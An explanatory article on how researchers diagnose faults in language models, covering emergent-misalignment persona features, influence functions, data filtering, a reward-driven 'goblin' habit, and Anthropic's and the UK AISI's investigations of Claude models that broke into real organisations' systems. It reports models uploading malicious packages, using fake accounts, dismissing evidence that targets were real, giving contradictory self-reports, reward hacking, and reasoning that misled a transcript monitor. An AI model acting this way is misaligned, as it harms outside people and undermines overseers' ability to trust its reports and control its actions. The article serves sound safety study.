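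However, the toxic persona feature doesn't explain everything the fine-tuned models did. In a broader set of tests, steering with it produced illegal recommendations 54% of the time but no factual errors, while the models trained on bad advice got facts wrong between 61% and 92% of the time. Strengthening a sarcasm feature produced factual errors 22% of the time, but no single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's full pattern of misbehaviour.

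Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, because strengthening them makes the training answers more likely. Those characters also do other bad things. The steering experiments are good evidence that the persona features produce the broad misbehaviour, but the rest of the account is an inference. Researchers could test it by holding the persona features at their original level throughout fine-tuning and checking whether the model still becomes broadly misaligned.

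### Features that weakened, and how training reversed the damage

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, examines the other end of the ranking, the 1,000 features whose activation fell most. Many of the features that could restore good behaviour represented giving advice or answering questions. The feature whose activation fell most, which the researchers named the "assistant persona" feature, was most active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Strengthening it reduced misalignment to below 1% across the fine-tuned models, and less than 1% of answers were incoherent.

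Weakening many of these features in the original model did little to make it malicious, so OpenAI describes the toxic persona as driving misalignment and the assistant features as protecting against it. This fits the results, but a strong enough push towards ordinary, helpful answers might correct many kinds of misbehaviour, whatever their cause. The successful repair is therefore only weak evidence that losing the assistant features helped cause the misalignment.

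More training also reversed the damage. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 120 examples, its misalignment score fell from 17.7% to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, bringing the score down to 0.5% after 35 training steps.

However, the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Training on correct answers about another subject may therefore stop the misbehaviour from spreading without fully removing the original fault. Some other kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

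The researchers describe their case as relatively easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, a grading model could detect it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. A fault that develops during months of varied training may account for a much smaller share of what the training changed.

### The traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves

Narrow fine-tuning may be easy to diagnose partly because it changes a model's activations on almost any text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models from before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. For each of the first five token positions *j*, they computed the average difference in a middle layer:

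*δ*(*j*) = average of [*h*(fine-tuned, *j*) − *h*(original, *j*)]

The method, called the activation difference lens, offers two ways to interpret *δ*. One is to insert *δ* into a prompt that gets the model to repeat a token, and see which tokens the model then favours. The other is to steer the fine-tuned model with *δ* and read what it writes.

In one case, researchers had fine-tuned a model only on sequences of numbers, which made it favour cats. The difference on unrelated web text still pointed to words such as "cat", "kitty" and "tiger".

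Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what 33 fine-tuned models had been trained for. The agent was allowed five prompts to each pair of models and identified the general aim in 91% of cases. An agent without the activation differences identified it in only 39%, even with 50 prompts. For more specific descriptions, the success rates were 30% and 1%, respectively.

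The researchers suspected overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can improve its predictions by favouring baking in every context. They tested this by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along *δ* with the original model's values. After this change, the models became worse at predicting their training data. Two of the three models tested became better at predicting unrelated text, as expected if they had overfitted.

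Adding one unrelated document for every ten fine-tuning examples made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of each, the agents on average could no longer identify the general aim. The extra text sometimes made the models, especially one Llama model, worse at learning what the researchers wanted to teach them. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace.

This matters because researchers often test diagnostic tools on models they have trained to have a known fault, which lets them check the diagnosis. But if narrow fine-tuning created the fault, a tool may succeed by detecting the topic of the training data, which affects the model even on unrelated text. Its success rate would then overstate how well it finds faults that arise in ordinary training. Narrow fine-tuning may also have made the persona features easier for OpenAI to find, but that doesn't undermine the steering experiments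 that established what those features do.

### What an influence function estimates

Comparing versions can identify the stage of training that introduced a fault, but a stage may involve millions of examples. To measure one example's effect exactly, a developer would have to remove it, retrain the model and compare the results. Influence functions estimate that effect without retraining.

The calculation imagines giving one example *z* a little extra weight, *ε*. Following the notation of Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, training would then find

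*θ*(*ε*) = the weights *θ* that minimise (1/*N*) Σ*L*(*z*ᵢ, *θ*) + *εL*(*z*, *θ*)

where *N* is the number of examples and *L* is the loss on an example. Let *f* measure the behaviour under investigation, such as the log-probability of the chemist's invented fifth paper. The influence of *z* is the rate at which *f* changes as *ε* increases from zero:

*I*(*z*) = −∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

The gradient ∇*L*(*z*) points in the direction that increases the loss on *z*, and training moves the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign. *H*, the Hessian, is a table of how the average loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse estimates how far the weights would move before the loss on the rest of the training data stopped them. ∇*f* converts that movement into a change in the behaviour. A positive score means giving the example more weight in training should strengthen the behaviour.

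Suppose a model has a single weight, ∇*f* is 3, *H* is 2 and ∇*L*(*z*) is −4. The influence is −3 × ½ × (−4) = 6. Removing the example is equivalent to setting *ε* to −1/*N*, so with 1,000 examples the formula predicts that *f* will fall by 0.006.

The full Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has 49 quintillion entries, so researchers must approximate it. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reports that even with an approximation, scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time spent preparing the inverse Hessian. Measuring how strongly each example activated a relevant direction took 57 seconds.

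The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large networks. It predicts the effect of a tiny change in the weight of one example, so it can miss the combined effect of a group of examples.

### Whether the flagged examples are relevant

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested the method by training small models with and without the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact. They selected test questions that only the model trained on the full data got right, then checked the ten training sentences that the influence functions ranked highest.

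For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten training examples contained the right construction. The figure was at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself", although a keyword search found those perfectly, and at most 35% for facts. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that benchmarks disagree about whether keyword search or gradient-based methods do better.

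The other sentences may still have been relevant. For facts learned from Wikipedia, only 19% of the top sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. A model could learn something useful from many separate mentions of Paris, but a developer looking for the source of a false claim would have to read a lot of indirect evidence.

Kowal and colleagues tried to avoid superficial matches by making *f* the activation of a chosen direction, such as one for "evil", instead of the probability of a particular answer. They tested this on emergent misalignment, using datasets in which half the examples were bad. Retraining without the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the misbehaviour, and the new measure worked better than the standard one. Training on only those examples made the misbehaviour worse. The high-scoring examples therefore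 helped cause the fault, at least where it came from a distinct half of a small dataset.

### Removing the data without removing the behaviour

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee tried the same approach on ordinary training data in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* and got a very different result. They first tested their methods on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. They used several methods to choose 6,000 examples to remove, retraining the model each time.

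| How they chose the examples | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| A language model reading each example | 97.3% | 0.0% |

Influence functions did only slightly better than random removal, even though they removed more bad examples than the activation method did. Having another model read the data worked best.

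Rosser and Lee then examined seven habits of a model based on OLMo 3, whose training data is public. These included using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. They fine-tuned the model on about 25,000 examples, removed the 10% or 25% that each method ranked highest, and retrained it. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say it less often.

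Fine-tuning on programming problems alone also produced most of the habits. Rosser and Lee suspect that earlier training had already taught the model an assistant character with these habits, and that almost any fine-tuning as an assistant brings it out. Filtering was somewhat more effective when they started from a version of the model without some of this earlier training. They used a small fraction of the usual fine-tuning data, so the result may differ at full scale.

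Refusing harmful requests was the exception. Removing the flagged examples reduced refusals, and adding flagged examples to the programming data brought refusals back. The evidence that training caused the habit is therefore much stronger for refusal than for the others.

A fault can come from the training data even if removing some examples doesn't fix it. If thousands of examples each teach the same habit, the remaining ones may be enough to produce it, much as one attention head can compensate for the loss of another. An excessive preference for complete lists could easily be spread through a training set in this way, and the developer would then find no small group of examples that explains the invented fifth paper.

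Flagged examples may also help repair a fault they didn't cause. Luo and colleagues used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data for four open models, aiming to change how often the models declined to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in these examples could make the models decline more or less often, with larger effects than rewriting random examples. But the rewritten answers taught the models something new, so this doesn't show that the original answers caused the behaviour.

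### How ChatGPT came to mention goblins

Developers can also examine the rewards used in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation into why its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%.

The first useful clue was that goblin mentions were concentrated in "Nerdy", a personality that users could choose for ChatGPT. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

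Investigators then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. This is direct evidence of how the reward behaved, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the words, because answers that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the answer again would have separated the effect of the word from the effect of a playful style.

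The habit also appeared without the Nerdy personality, although OpenAI had applied the reward only when that personality was in use. During training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, so OpenAI inferred that the habit had spread beyond the Nerdy personality. It also found many creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and proposed that reusing the models' own answers as training data had reinforced the habit. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence is correlational. OpenAI doesn't report training two otherwise identical models, one with the reward and one without.

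OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions fell. They would have fallen even if the reward had played no part, because the personality's instructions encouraged playful language. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigators found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 despite never having a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress such mentions.

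## How Anthropic investigated Claude's unauthorised access to outside systems

ChatGPT's goblin habit was harmless. In the same year, Anthropic had to explain a more serious problem, in which several Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests that should not have been connected to the internet.

### The incidents and the first explanation

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for signs of internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the search found. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt set no limits on where the model could look. It stated that the model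 had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In four separate runs, it attacked the company's systems.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python packages. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
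- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It looked for another and broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped when it recognised the company as real.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system. The model had earlier made its target unreachable by accident and tried eight times to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work.

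In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been misinformed about their environment, and in their written reasoning they regularly described the internet as a simulation. The newest of the three models had also stopped on its own, which gave the company "cautious optimism".

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, added two problems with the models themselves, and Anthropic set out the evidence for them in a much longer assessment in September. The first problem was biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action. The second was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on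 what Claude said it believed.

### Four methods and their limits

The investigators began by reading the models' written reasoning alongside their actions. The reasoning is the most direct record of why a model acted, but it doesn't include everything that influences the model.

The investigators also cut transcripts off at chosen points, inserted a question and recorded Claude's answers. The wording affected the answers. For example, Claude often responded differently to "What's going on?" than to "Are you connected to the real internet?"

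Anthropic used interpretability tools to gather evidence that didn't depend on the model's own account. These included natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions that can contain invented details. Anthropic also edited transcripts and let the model continue from them, a form of counterfactual replay. Another model usually supplied the responses to tool calls in these replays, and those responses may have been unrealistic. The transcripts also kept any harmful actions from before the point where the model resumed, so it might have misbehaved partly because it was continuing what it had already done.

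Anthropic's researchers trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions most, because they had the most experience interpreting them. That experience helps them recognise misleading answers, but both methods depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting it honestly, which was in doubt. The researchers also used language models to classify most of the results. They had more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both conditions.

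### What Mythos 5 could recognise

To find out whether Mythos 5 could tell that it was on the real internet, the researchers showed each tool result from the run to separate copies of the model, without the preceding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified only three results (about 1%) as real in its reasoning. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and left the question open for the other 27%.

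Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence, but the comparison overstates its bias. The copies had to answer the question, while the model in the run could ignore it. The copies also hadn't seen the false statement that there was no internet access, which gave the model in the run a legitimate reason to doubt that a website was real. Giving the copies that statement with each result would have made the comparison fairer.

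The results of a second experiment are harder to explain by the prompt alone, because the prompt contained the same false statement throughout the run. The researchers paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of answers shortly after committing to the upload, but in only about 15% by action 250 and almost none when it published the package, around action 1,400.

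The harness twice replaced the long record of the run with a summary, a step called compaction. Acknowledgements fell to nearly zero after the first compaction but jumped to about 40% after the second. The model's stated belief evidently depended on what was in its context as well as on the evidence it had collected, though compaction didn't shift it in a consistent direction.

### Changing the evidence

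The researchers edited transcripts to test whether the belief affected the model's actions. In the first row below, they made the tool results look more real just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, for example by adding details from genuine security certificates.

| Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|
| Stronger signs that the system was real | The model said that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but the rate of actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45% |
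| One line stating that the host was live on the public internet | No run continued the upload by the original route, though 22% looked for a simulated way to do it |
| A reminder of the task's scope, immediately before the action | 90% of runs stopped |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | 40% of runs stopped |

Stronger signs of realism changed the model's written reasoning far more than its actions. An investigator who read only the reasoning would have thought the first edit had worked.

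The second row is evidence against complete indifference to harm, because an indifferent model would have continued the upload. But it doesn't show whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation. The model may have believed this and needed overwhelming evidence to change its mind, or it may have been using the simulation as an excuse that it could no longer use after the line. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

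The last two rows suggest that the model's own activity weakened the instruction's effect, and Anthropic suspects that this activity also affected how the model interpreted new evidence. The reminder's success is good evidence that it can fix the problem, but it doesn't show which belief or motive was responsible.

### A model's explanation of itself

Mythos 5's answers were also inconsistent. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of cases when asked normally and 27% when told its answer was a private note the operators wouldn't read. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or narrowed its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1–2% or less when challenged, despite having no new evidence.

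These contradictions show that at least some of the answers weren't honest reports of a settled belief, but not which answers were accurate. Asking the question may have produced the belief the investigators were trying to measure.

Claude's confessions should also be interpreted with caution. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of answers that it was authorised to enter the real company's system. When the researchers asked who had granted this permission and what it should do if it couldn't name anyone, it always conceded that it wasn't authorised. This shows that it could reach the right conclusion with help. Because the question was leading, the concession is weak evidence that the model knew it was unauthorised when it attacked.

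The written reasoning also led one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which checks transcripts after a run, to mistakenly treat the environment as simulated, so it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions, tool results and user messages, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### What the activations added

The investigators looked for doubts that Mythos 5 hadn't put into words. One of their tools was the template lens, or T-lens. To build a template for a word *w*, researchers average the activations that come just before *w* in a large body of text. The lens then scores a new activation *h* by how closely it resembles that average:

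score(*w*) = similarity(*h*, average activation before *w*)

If *h* resembles the template for "perhaps", the network is in a state that often comes before a hedge, even if the model doesn't write one. Unlike the Jacobian lens, the template lens measures only this resemblance. It scores one word at a time and doesn't identify what the "perhaps" is about.

Templates for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences. The difference is small, and some of the uncertainty could have been about whether the next step would work.

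The natural language autoencoder gave a similar hint. In the text near 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated. For 44 of these actions (19%), the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that something was real, although the nearby text didn't. Anthropic reports no matched control, so it is unclear how often the autoencoder would produce such descriptions anyway.

Descriptions of the model's answers to questions sometimes mentioned rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing". A stable signal of this kind appeared in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%). But the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, so the phrase may simply describe that argument. Anthropic considers the interpretability results inconclusive on their own, and the case for biased reasoning would be nearly as strong without them.

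### Different causes behind the other break-ins

The same edits had different effects on the other models. Opus 4.7's main error was assuming that it had permission. It already accepted that the company was real, so a registration record showing an established business made little difference. It acted against the company's system in 69% of runs without the record and 67% with it. A notice that access was forbidden reduced this to 23%, and in most of those runs the model read without changing anything. A firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero.

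The internal research model had considered at length whether the internet was real. A separate copy, shown the evidence one piece at a time, attributed 66% of it to real systems, while the model had attributed 31% to them in its original reasoning. This gap is much smaller than Mythos 5's, but it covers only the period when the model was actively considering the question.

Replay also showed that this model's original decision to stop was a lucky outcome. When the researchers restarted it from the point where it had recognised the company and backed off, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. Changing the company's name and details to look fictional reduced this to zero, so the recognition did matter. These results undermine the July report's suggestion that the decision was a possible sign that newer models behaved better.

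The model was much more willing to abandon the whole task. When the researchers' instructions allowed it to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it always quit within four turns of finding that its target was gone. A developer who concluded only that the model was reckless would have missed this simple remedy.

### Recreating the failure from the start

Because these replays began with misbehaviour already in the record, Anthropic also built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving someone, in 82% of 150 runs. The figures for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were 31% and 33%.

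In every harmful run, the model had said something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 usually treated the whole environment as simulated, but in 24% of its harmful runs it accepted that the systems were real and said the people were bots or actors. This time the environment really was simulated, so the runs don't measure how often the models would make the same mistake with real people. The program playing the other roles was also meant to provoke misbehaviour, which probably raised the rates.

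The models couldn't complete a second set of tasks without probing or crossing the boundary of their test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worse than all its other production models across the replications, but in this test the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70% of runs.

### The search through the training

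Anthropic could not identify a single root cause in training. It first measured biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Mythos 5 averaged about 4, better than most older models but worse than its predecessor Mythos Preview (2.4) and the newer Opus 5 (1.7) and Mythos 5.1 (1.6).

The researchers then looked for milder versions of the behaviour during reinforcement learning. These often included reasoning that a forbidden shortcut was acceptable because the tests wouldn't check for it. Such reasoning appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. If the rewards had consistently encouraged it, the rate should have risen. However, the fall is weaker evidence about the severe form, because the rate of the mild form didn't track the severity scores across models.

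They also found behaviour in training that more closely matched the incident. In about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that the environment was simulated. Many of these episodes were computer tasks in which a flaw made the intended solution unavailable. The websites in these tasks were in fact fake, so training on them may have taught the model to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure. These justifications also became less common as training continued.

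The strongest training evidence concerns early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle and stopping. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and another that omitted them and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version more usable, and Anthropic released it after seeing only a small decline in its alignment test results. The company now calls removing the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

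A later experiment supports part of that judgement. The researchers took a checkpoint from midway through reinforcement learning, which scored 5.2 for biased reasoning, and continued training it with a broader set of these exercises. The score fell to 2.8. The released model, which came from the same checkpoint, scored 4.1. The bias was already present at that checkpoint, so the lack of broader exercises afterwards can't have created it, but including them would probably have reduced it further.

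Anthropic also suspects reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments that allowed this. In one simulation, that model attacked an outside service in 38% of runs, while no production model, including Mythos 5, did so. Reward hacking can evidently produce this kind of attack, but the experiment doesn't establish that it led Mythos 5 to attack.

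### The British incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and used fake accounts to push for its approval. AISI (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

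In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) worked from the summary that compaction produced shortly before the attack. They first removed words such as "persona" that wrongly described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 facts indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped the attack in all but three runs.

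This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a single line about the public internet stopped the original upload. But Anthropic put its line in the latest tool result, while AISI put its facts in a summary of earlier work. The difference fits the momentum effect, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

Järviniemi and colleagues also catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument that models used to conclude that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, although many human programmers keep such files. Mythos 5 made more invalid arguments than any other model tested, and all of them supported continuing. This pattern is less informative than it seems, because the maintainer was real and invalid arguments for that true conclusion would have been harder to notice.

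In AISI's wider test of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had much higher rates in Anthropic's exercises, at 31% and 33%, but those exercises counted more kinds of harm and used different scenarios. Both tests showed a large improvement after Mythos 5, but they gave very different estimates of the remaining risk.

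It is also uncertain why newer models behave better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether the cause is improved training or the models' recognition that someone is testing them. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models raised it much more often.

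Both organisations have arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to review their evidence. METR's agreement with Anthropic covers an initial eight weeks and gives it access to employees, who may share confidential information, and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### How the network and the model share responsibility

The harm depended on both the open connection and the model's reasoning. The models could not have reached the outside systems from a sealed environment, and the open connection would have done no harm if Mythos 5 had stopped when the evidence suggested a real target. When researchers gave Opus 5 the same transcript at the point where Mythos 5 committed to the upload, Opus 5 declined to proceed on the next turn in every sample.

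The test's prompt was at fault as well as its network. It made a false statement about internet access instead of telling Claude not to use the internet, and it never defined the permitted targets. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to phrase boundaries as instructions and to confirm that each exercise has a solution. Results with the scope reminder and the option to end the task suggest that such changes would prevent many attacks, even by models with the same weaknesses.

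Mythos 5's reasoning is hard to blame mainly on Anthropic's misconfiguration, because in the AISI incident the model also dismissed evidence that its targets were real, and there testers had connected it to the internet intentionally. AISI's set-up was also permissive, and the institute acknowledged that its own design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree", according to The Record.

The operators' share of the responsibility differs between incidents. It is larger in the early Opus 4.6 case, because the model repeatedly tried to stop and the harness prevented it. Mythos 5 kept going despite having much more evidence against its account of events. To measure how much the false statement contributed in that case, Anthropic would have to rerun the exercise from the beginning in a sealed copy of the environment, with only that sentence removed.

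## How an attribution can be wrong

The investigators of the Claude incidents had to allow for the possibility that a model's account of itself was misleading. Experiments on a network's components avoid that problem, but they can also lead to wrong conclusions, even when every measurement is accurate.

In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed that a component can seem specific to one behavior when it isn't, using a chip from early home computers that engineers already understood completely. For *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they simulated the chip running three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and disabled each of about 3,500 transistors in turn, much as a neuroscientist might study brain damage. Almost half of the transistors made no difference, and almost half stopped all three games. Some of the others stopped only one game. It would be wrong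 to call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", because each transistor helps with elementary operations such as adding binary numbers, and a game fails if it happens to depend on the missing operation.

The experiment correctly identified parts that Donkey Kong needed, but it gave the wrong idea of what they did. Trying more games would probably have exposed the mistake. Likewise, an investigator who removes an attention head should test the model's other abilities.

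### Components that compensate for a loss

Ablation can also miss a component that matters. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of individual layers in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model as it recalled facts. They compared how far the answer's logit fell with how much the layer's original output directly added to it. The fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, because later layers may also use that output, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later parts of the network compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution.

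This is called self-repair, and Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the removed head's direct effect

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text, but its size varied greatly between tokens. Removing a helpful head sometimes improved the prediction.

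Perhaps 30% of the effect came from normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so even if no other component compensates for the loss, the rescaling enlarges whatever remains, including any other support for the answer.

Self-repair can easily lead an investigator to conclude that important heads hardly matter. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the smallest GPT-2, removing the three name movers that handle the sentences about John and Mary changes the right name's lead by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight known backup heads make up for the loss. Removing the backup heads along with the name movers does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would predict.

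Gong and colleagues prove that measuring components one at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their method therefore starts by removing a set of suspects, *S*, and gives every other component *u* a score:

score(*u*) = (effect of removing *u* when *S* is already gone) − (effect of removing *u* from the intact model)

A randomly chosen backup head scored higher than a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when the researchers first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the method depends on removing the right heads first. Some heads that aren't known backups also ranked near the top.

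*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that components that seem to be backups, switching on when another component fails, are usually active all along as counterweights. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to an answer's logit and a later neuron always cancels half of the head's contribution. Removing the head also removes the cancellation, so the logit falls by 1.0 instead of 2.0. The smaller drop makes it look as if something has replaced the head, when the neuron has only stopped opposing it.

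Partial removal can help distinguish the two explanations. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal falls below some level, while a counterweight should respond in proportion. Ahmad and colleagues asked four open models whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the difference between the right and wrong verdicts. They set these neurons to several values between their activations on the true and false versions of a statement. Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 responded roughly linearly, and 52 of those were counterweights. In the John and Mary task, seven of the ten heads they could test also did, and all seven were counterweights.

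This is good evidence that many apparent backups are counterweights, but not that all are. Three of the ten heads didn't fit, and the researchers had chosen the 81 candidates because their outputs favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsehood. If the counterweight explanation is right, the small effect of an ablation can accurately measure what a head adds after the cancellation, but it doesn't show that the head does little or that another part has learned to replace it.

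### Faults with no single location

Some failures may not come from a small group of components. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, reworded 677 school mathematics problems in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing a name or writing "$5" as "5 dollars". Mistral-7B solved the original but not the reworded version in 45.1% of cases, Llama-3-8B in 33.5% and Qwen2.5-7B in 28.8%.

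For 60 of these failures in each model, the researchers copied activations from the original problem into the reworded one, one layer at a time and only at the token positions where the two runs diverged.

| Model | Failures corrected by patching | Corrected by removing one layer's attention | Corrected by removing one layer's MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 43 of 60 (71.7%) | Not compared here | 46 of 60 |
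| Mistral-7B | 3 of 60 (5.0%) | 27 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 60 | 24 of 60 | 29 of 60 |

Han and colleagues conclude that Llama's failures pass through a narrow part of the network, while Mistral's and Qwen's are spread out. If several layers each carry part of an error, correcting one layer leaves the rest of the error in place.

The zero for Qwen is suspicious, however. Restoring all the changed tokens in the earliest layers is almost the same as restoring the original problem, which the model had solved, so a complete patch there should have corrected many failures. The patch may have missed part of the difference, for example because the reworded text had a different number of tokens.

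The results in the last two columns also need caution, because a failure counted as corrected if removing any one layer produced the right answer. Qwen has 28 layers and each was tried, so every problem had 28 chances, and a model that is close to the right answer might reach it after almost any disturbance. Adding random noise of the same size would show how often this happens.

Even when a fault is well located, it can be hard to find a repair that works across problems. The patches used activations from the correct solution to the same problem. When Han and colleagues instead used one set of steering vectors for all problems, they corrected only 12.2% of Llama's failures, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's. To look for a fault spread across layers, an investigator can patch several layers at once, then reduce the group until the correction stops working.

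### Edits that the model would never make

Zero ablation and strong steering can both push an activation beyond anything that normal inputs produce. Ahmad and colleagues offer a scale for judging how far an edit goes. If *v* is the value that an experimenter imposes on a neuron, then

*λ* = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ

where *m* is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two prompts of a contrast pair, and Δ is the second activation minus the first. The first prompt's own value gives +1, the second's gives −1, and the midpoint gives 0.

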